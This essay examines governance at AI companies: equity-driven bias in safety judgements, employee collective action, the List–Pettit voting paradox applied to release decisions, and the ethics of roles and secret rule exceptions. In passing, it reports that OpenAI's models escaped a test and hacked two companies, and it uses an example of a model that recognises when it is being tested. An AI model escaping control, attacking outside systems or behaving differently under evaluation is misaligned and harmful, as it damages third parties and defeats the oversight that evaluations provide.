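Employees of leading AI companies have a lot of money at stake when they decide whether a model is safe or whether to leave. One reader of Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers at about $550,000 a year, and much of the pay comes in shares. Suppose an engineer has $4 million in shares and expects a six-month pause to cut their value by a quarter. If she persuades the company to pause, she can expect to lose $1 million. She may still judge the evidence honestly, but if she concludes that no pause is necessary, outsiders have good reason to discount her opinion.

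Another reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares, given that his work could lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that there was a conflict. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security, and said he might give them up later. An Anthropic employee in the discussion thought that shares had almost no effect on his own judgement. He was more concerned about the influence of his friends, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. A sceptic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both may be right, in which case giving up the shares would remove only part of the bias.

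Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict. According to the same discussion, Anthropic adds $3 for every dollar of shares that some early employees donate, on up to half of their holdings. An employee who pledged $1 million of shares could therefore direct $4 million to charity. If the shares lost a quarter of their value, the charities could lose $1 million, so even an employee who didn't care about her own wealth might hesitate to recommend a pause.

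Leaving before one's shares vest is better evidence of sincerity. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his vested, although he still has shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But a sincere forecast can still be wrong, and people who leave can have reasons to exaggerate, such as wanting public attention or having a new employer that campaigns about the danger.

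Companies could reduce the bias by paying the people who judge safety in cash rather than shares, while keeping their total pay comparable with their colleagues'. Carlsmith worried that paying safety staff less would push good researchers towards making models more capable. Employees can also protect themselves, and Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. An engineer with a large mortgage and no savings outside the company will find it much harder to act on her doubts.

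### Acting together

Employees have more power when they act together, because a company can replace one researcher in a few weeks but can't easily replace half a team that leaves on the same day. This power can weaken oversight as well as strengthen it. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and he returned within days. The employees had overruled the body responsible for restraining the company, and many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of shares.

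On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research could advance AI faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research. They didn't call for an immediate slowdown or threaten to strike or resign.

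The signatories wanted governments involved because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone stopped. Carlsmith disagrees with people who think a company in this position should act as it wants all of them to act. He argues that some developers say they will continue regardless, so a good example won't stop them. An agreement would need a way to detect and stop these developers, and the signatories were asking for tools of that kind.

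By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). Support varied widely between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a rough count from the first evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
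| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's low share fits Hirschman's theory. El Observador names eight people who left the company in 2024 and criticised it publicly, and at least one of them, Leike, signed the statement as an Anthropic employee. But eight people can't account for a difference of hundreds of signatures. Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed, which probably made signing feel safer for its employees. Employees whose leaders had kept quiet took more of a risk by signing.

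The number of signatures overstates how much the signatories agreed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "a deadly race" that people had to slow down to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thought the wording was far too mild. He said engineers who disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shared some of Soares's frustration but thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

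OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as soon as it appeared. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI said the world might one day need to pace AI development. By early October, Altman and Dario Amodei had both spoken at the UN Security Council, and Bengio thought their speeches were very similar to his own, in which he called for a slowdown. The employees probably made it easier for the two chief executives to speak this way. But a week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked two companies, including Hugging Face, and Altman was already talking about slowing down because of it.

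Results in law are harder to find. In September, Benton thought companies still lacked the political support and legal protection to restrain themselves together, since an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law. Wiblin criticises Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill under which the government could halt a model's training only by proving an imminent risk in court, and would have to prove it again after 45 days. Anthropic had earlier endorsed a call for better ways to slow AI down, but the method in its draft would be very hard to use. Amodei's proposals in November would give the government more power to block risky training, so Anthropic's leaders may have moved closer to what its employees had asked for.

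Employees could put more pressure on companies with a conditional pledge. Each person would promise to refuse a certain kind of work, such as training a model that had failed a required safety test, but only after 60% of the people who did that work had made the same promise. Nobody would have to risk their job alone, and the company would struggle to replace so many specialists at once. But a pledge at one company would not stop its rivals, so employees who wanted to slow the whole industry would need people at several companies to join.

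## Whether one standard can serve both institution and individual

Employees who act together have to settle what they jointly believe, and so does a company that asks several experts whether to release a model. This is hard because a group's judgements can contradict each other even when each member's judgements are consistent.

### Three reviewers and a contradiction

Suppose a company will pause work on a model if and only if it has crossed a threshold and its safeguards are inadequate. Three reviewers vote. The biologist thinks both conditions hold. The security specialist agrees that the model has crossed the threshold but thinks the safeguards are adequate. The statistician thinks the safeguards are inadequate but doesn't think the model has crossed the threshold.

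| Reviewer | Has the model crossed the threshold? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security specialist | Yes | No | No |
| Statistician | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every reviewer has applied the rule correctly. But the majority believes that both conditions for a pause hold and that the company shouldn't pause.

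Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed how widely it applies. In an example from their 2002 paper *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, three workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Most think the danger is serious, most think the guard would work, and most think they could bear the loss of pay. But each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against buying the guard.

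A company can also contradict itself gradually. It might accept in March that a model has crossed a threshold, accept in June that the filters are too weak, and approve the release in September. If different people make these decisions, they may not notice the contradiction.

List and Pettit proved that no voting system can fully solve the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent claims and whether both are true. The group's judgements should be complete, so that it accepts either each claim or its opposite, and consistent, so that it never accepts both. They should also be deductively closed, which means that the group accepts whatever follows from its other judgements. The theorem says that no procedure can guarantee all this while meeting three conditions:

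- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every combination of opinions that rational members might hold.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which opinion.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a claim depends only on members' judgements of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

Two of the three reviewers accept that the model has crossed the threshold, two accept that the safeguards are inadequate, and two accept that these claims are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat equally supported claims alike, so it must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the first two claims are both true, because it hasn't accepted that they are not. It must then accept each of them separately, which contradicts accepting none.

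### Voting on reasons or on the result

The company has to choose what the reviewers vote on. If they voted only on the two conditions and the company worked out the decision from the results, it would pause. If they voted only on whether to pause, it would carry on. Both procedures are consistent, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* notes, they can give opposite results.

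Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of judging each condition correctly, and their errors are independent. When a pause is needed, voting on the conditions produces one about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting on the pause itself. When the model has crossed the threshold but the safeguards are adequate, voting on the conditions causes an unnecessary pause about 9% of the time, compared with 7%. A company that considers a missed danger worse than a short delay should therefore prefer to vote on the conditions.

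That preference depends on how the company words its rule. If the rule were to release a model when its tests are valid and its safeguards are adequate, voting on the conditions would make release more likely. A company should choose the procedure when it writes the rule, before anyone knows which side it will favour.

Voting on the conditions also leaves a record of the group's reasons, which an auditor or a worried employee can check. But people may disagree about which questions should come first. A reviewer who is very sure that the model is safe overall may take this as evidence that one of the conditions is false.

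List and Pettit consider several other ways to avoid contradictions. A company can let one person make the final decision, as Anthropic and OpenAI largely do with their chief executives, but then the decision is only as good as that person's judgement. It can also accept only claims with more than two-thirds support, which is enough to prevent contradictory answers to three linked questions. None of the three claims about this model has that much support, so the company would need a default, and the choice of default would decide the case.

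Discussion may help too. If the biologist persuaded the statistician that the model had crossed the threshold, the majority would favour a pause and the contradiction would disappear. But people can also agree because they are tired or deferential.

If the company votes on the conditions, it will pause even though two of its three reviewers think it shouldn't. Nobody has misapplied the rule. A company may therefore have good reason to reach a decision that most of the people involved would not have made, which raises the question of whether the same standard can govern both the company and the individuals.

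### One standard for everyone

Two earlier cases, slightly changed, help to compare the answers philosophers have given. In one, the engineer who is confident her update is harmless secretly skips the three-day test. In the other, an evaluator openly holds up a release for three days without permission because he has found signs that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

The simplest answer is that the company and its employees should both do whatever has the best consequences, and treat rules only as tools for achieving this. Smart defends this view in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He separates whether an act is right from whether it is wise to praise it. He imagines a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 who rescues a drowning stranger who turns out to be Hitler. For Smart, the rescue was the wrong act, but people might still give the man a medal,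 because the desire to save lives usually does good. Similarly, a company could reprimand an engineer whose shortcut did good if the reprimand would prevent worse shortcuts by others.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that most justified exceptions are really more complicated rules. A man who thinks he may lie about how he voted in a secret ballot must accept that anyone else may do so for the same reasons. Likewise, if the engineer may skip the test because the update is harmless, so may everyone with an equally harmless update.

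Sidgwick also considered acts that do good only while they remain rare, just as one traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. He thought a conscientious person could seldom use this excuse to break a moral rule, because people would stop feeling bound by the rule once they accepted that anyone could break it. But he accepted that it might be right to do privately "what it would not be right to advocate openly", and added that people who believe this should keep the belief fairly quiet.

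This view is coherent because the same standard applies to both the act and the company's response. Similarly, Sidgwick found that people commonly think some rebellions are necessary, but also that the authorities should always resist rebellion. On this view, the evaluator is right to delay the release if the danger is likely enough. But the engineer may also be right to skip the test, and doing so secretly strengthens her case because her colleagues won't copy her.

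Smart would warn her that she may be biased. G. E. Moore, another consequentialist, went further and argued that people should never calculate the consequences in particular cases. Smart thought this exaggerated both the value of rules and the strength of unconscious bias. Either warning might stop her, but neither explains what is wrong with deceiving the people who rely on the test if her calculation is correct.

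### Duties that come with a job

Other philosophers think a job creates duties of its own. Michael Hardimon defined a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role. In a passage that Simmons quotes, he says the role's function determines what the obligation requires, and the obligation's force "flows from the role". Hardimon thought philosophers had been wrong to explain such duties mainly by people's agreement to take the job. Simmons replied in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996) that a version of that explanation is true.

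The dispute matters when a job changes. An engineer who joined a company to run safety tests may find three years later that she spends most of her time making models more capable. If her duties come from what she agreed to, she can say that she never accepted this work. If they come from the role, the company may be able to change them by changing the role, unless no role could justify its new function.

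The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, explains why institutions may need different principles from individuals. He thinks morality is concerned both with what happens and with what each person does. People need room for their own lives and friendships, so private morality lets them favour some people over others and doesn't require them to always pursue the best results. Public institutions have no private lives, so they should be more impartial and pay more attention to results, and they may sometimes use methods that individuals may not.

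Someone earning $2,000 a year who takes a rich man's wallet at gunpoint commits robbery, however much he needs the money, but a government may tax the rich man to help him. Nagel doesn't think the government's permission comes from adding up the permissions of private citizens. He thinks public and private morality come from the same basic concerns, which have different implications for institutions and for individuals.

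Nagel also describes an ethical division of labour. Legislators can concentrate on results partly because courts protect people's rights. A narrow role is legitimate only when someone else handles what it leaves out. A tester at an AI company can therefore limit herself to measuring what a model can do, as long as someone with the power to act considers whether to release it. If she learns that nobody reads her reports, she can no longer treat that decision as someone else's job.

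Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, compares three accounts of how a role affects what a person should do. In the first, the role adds reasons to those the person already has. In the second, it excludes every reason from outside the role. In the third, which Russell prefers, it excludes only some of them. When the evaluator scores a test, he should ignore the company's share price and his own opinion of its chief executive. He should still consider evidence that the model can recognise the test, because this affects whether the score means anything.

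The engineer does badly on this account. Other people rely on her to run the test, and keeping the omission secret makes it a worse breach of her role. The evaluator has a better case because his job is to find dangers. But he made a decision that belonged to someone else, and the idea of a role doesn't settle how strong his evidence must be. In *Just Doing My Job*, Wells (2024) uses a would-be whistleblower as an example of someone who feels a real conflict between morality and the norms of a role.

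A role can't excuse everything. Nagel points out that nobody acquires a duty to kill indebted gamblers by signing a contract with the Mafia. When officials receive orders to take part in a judicial murder or an unjust war, he thinks there is "no substitute for refusal and, if possible, resistance". They can sometimes blame the institution for part of what they did, but this excuse gets weaker the more power and independence they have, so it would help a junior tester more than a chief executive.

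Applbaum, in *Ethics for Adversaries*, is even more sceptical. He begins with Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. Sanson later executed the king, and then served each new faction by executing the one it had defeated. He did so with the same professional detachment throughout, which suggests that doing a job well is little evidence of whether anyone should do it.

Applbaum examines professions in which people work against each other, such as law, business and politics. Their members often defend harmful acts by saying that everyone consented to the rules, or that competition produces good results overall. He argues that an institution ordinarily can't make a wrong act permissible just by creating a role that requires it. An employee who helps to release a dangerous model therefore needs a justification beyond the fact that her job required it.

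### A conflict that companies can only manage

Alexander and Sherwin would expect the gap to remain however carefully the company designs its roles, because the company may have good reason to punish the engineer for skipping the test even if she had good reason to skip it.

These two claims are compatible, because one is about what the engineer should do and the other is about what the company should do. The difficulty appears when one person has to decide both. Suppose the engineer's manager knows the update was harmless and that he would have skipped the test himself. If he punishes her, he condemns an act he thinks was right, but if he doesn't, other engineers will learn that they can skip tests when they feel sure.

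Sidgwick would tell the manager to choose whichever response does the most good. Alexander and Sherwin would add that by punishing her he helps keep up the pretence that the rule is right in every case. Their description of his position seems more honest, but it gives him little help in deciding what to do.

The conflict is easier to manage in the evaluator's case, because the company can usually forgive a mistaken short delay without much harm. It could choose not to punish anyone who holds up a release openly, gives reasons and lets senior staff lift the hold after a review. Forgiving skipped tests on similar terms would be reckless, so the company can narrow the gap much more safely for cautious departures from the framework than for incautious ones.

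### Rules that a company can defend openly

A company might try to manage the conflict by telling everyone to obey the rule while privately letting a few people, whose judgement it trusts most, make exceptions. Sidgwick thought a very similar arrangement might sometimes be right.

Williams used the term "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, for an arrangement in which a ruling group calculates consequences in private while the public follows ordinary morality. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he argues that such a group must manipulate the people it governs. The rulers and the public would see the same society very differently, and Williams thought the arrangement would probably require coercion or severe political restrictions to last.

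Staff at an AI company would believe that every model goes through the required tests, while executives knew about the exceptions. Because of this false belief, employees might turn down other jobs, reassure regulators or defend the company in public. If the exceptions became known, nobody could be sure which of the company's earlier results to trust.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010) defends Sidgwick against this criticism. If consequences determine what is right, some acts may be right only because hardly anyone knows about them. They think this can also explain why people should accept consequentialism despite disapproving of some of its implications. But according to Hooker's *Publicity in morality*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong reasons for openness about ethics in most circumstances. Their argument therefore gives only weak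 support to a company that wants to make secret exceptions routinely.

An organisation can be open about a rule without disclosing every fact. For example, a company can announce that it won't publish details of its tests on pathogens, explain why, and let approved outsiders check the tests. Everyone then knows what the company is withholding and can object to the policy. A secret exemption, by contrast, works only while people hold a false belief about the rule.

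The engineer's act fails this requirement. A company couldn't announce that confident engineers may secretly skip tests and expect anyone to rely on the results. It could announce that small changes to a filter need only a one-day test, but then it would have changed the rule and the engineer would not need to act secretly. The evaluator's act is much easier to defend in public. A company could let any evaluator hold a release for up to three days after finding specific evidence that a test is invalid. OpenAI's rule about pausing training runs after a serious alarm already gives staff a similar power.

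However, a company can openly defend a bad rule. It could honestly announce that it will release any model no more dangerous than a rival's. The public would know about the risk but might still have no way to prevent it.

Openness can also do harm. Suppose a company would privately forgive an employee who leaked secrets to prevent a catastrophe. Announcing this might encourage ten mistaken leaks for every justified one. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could advise the company to say nothing. A company committed to openness could instead promise leniency to people who go to a regulator first, which would prevent much of the harm. It would still have to accept that a few people would misuse the promise, or that a few people with good reason to leak would stay silent because they expected punishment.

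### What better procedures can repair

Written exceptions deal with the cases a company can foresee. If engineers often want to skip the same test for the same kind of update, the company can study those updates and shorten the test for all of them. But Sidgwick warned that a more refined rule may do more harm than a simple one if the people applying it aren't ready for it. A framework with 50 exceptions would make it easier for a tired or biased employee to justify a mistake.

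Recording the reasons for departures helps a company learn which ones to allow. Suppose a company lets evaluators hold releases for three days and records 40 holds, eight of which uncover a serious danger. That rate of 20% is far above the threshold of about 3% at which such a delay was worthwhile in the earlier example, so the company would have good reason to let evaluators delay releases more readily.

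Records of skipped tests would be much less useful. In the same example, the engineer needed to be more than 99% sure that her update was safe. If 40 engineers skipped the test without incident, that would still be weak evidence that the danger was below 1%. The company would need about 300 safe updates in a row to be reasonably confident. It can collect that evidence without risk by running the tests and recording the results.

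Records would also have shown the contradiction among the three reviewers if the company had written down their votes on each condition, but the company would still have had to decide which vote to overrule.

Open revision can correct a bad rule for the next release, but it does less for an employee who must decide on Thursday whether to help with Friday's release. She can propose an amendment, but until the company adopts it she still has to follow the old rule or break it. The company could reduce this problem by letting a small group grant urgent waivers within a few hours and publish them afterwards.

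These procedures can't settle how much risk is acceptable. One executive may have more authority than another, but this doesn't make her tolerance for risk more correct. The company also can't write an exception for a danger nobody has imagined, so it will sometimes depend on an employee willing to break the rules.

### Calling the industry unsafe while taking part in it

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It can therefore say that AI companies are collectively taking too much risk and also that its own decision to keep building models is right.

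An AI company can truthfully say both that its industry's conduct is unsafe and that it would make things worse by leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies are racing to build more powerful AI and the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. That chance would fall to 1% if all five stopped, but it would rise to 10.2% if only the most careful company stopped, because the others would take its place.

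All five companies might believe they are the most careful, and at least four of them would be wrong. Sidgwick's point about exceptions implies that a company that excuses itself on these grounds must excuse any other company in the same position, so it should say what evidence would show that a company is in that position. Its opinion of its own character isn't enough. Outsiders would need to compare its safeguards with its rivals' and look for signs that its presence had made the rivals more careful or only made them hurry.

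Even a correct calculation wouldn't fully justify the company's actions. In Nagel's example, a government may impose taxes because it is impartial, answers to voters and operates within legal limits. An AI company that exposes everyone to a risk of catastrophe has much less claim to decide on their behalf. Applbaum's doubts about competition also apply, since the people who might die never agreed to take part in it.

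Williams also warns that someone who always takes the least bad step needed to prevent the worst outcome can end up in a disastrous contest with an opponent who knows this and keeps raising the stakes. Each step may look justified on its own. Williams thought that people limit such conflicts only if they are firmly disposed to hold back, even when holding back may turn out badly in a particular case.

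An AI company in a race could reason in the same way, releasing each model because the alternative was to let a rival lead. Anthropic had reasonable objections to its old pledge to pause, but its present promises to delay depend on what its competitors do, so they give it little protection against this kind of escalation. For that, it would need some limits that hold whatever its rivals do, or a law that binds all the companies.

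A company that blames the race should therefore welcome a law that would end it. Anthropic's record is mixed, because the draft bill it circulated in Congress was weaker than the proposals Dario Amodei published in November 2026. If Congress considered those proposals and Anthropic lobbied to weaken them, it would be much harder to believe that only its rivals kept it in the race.
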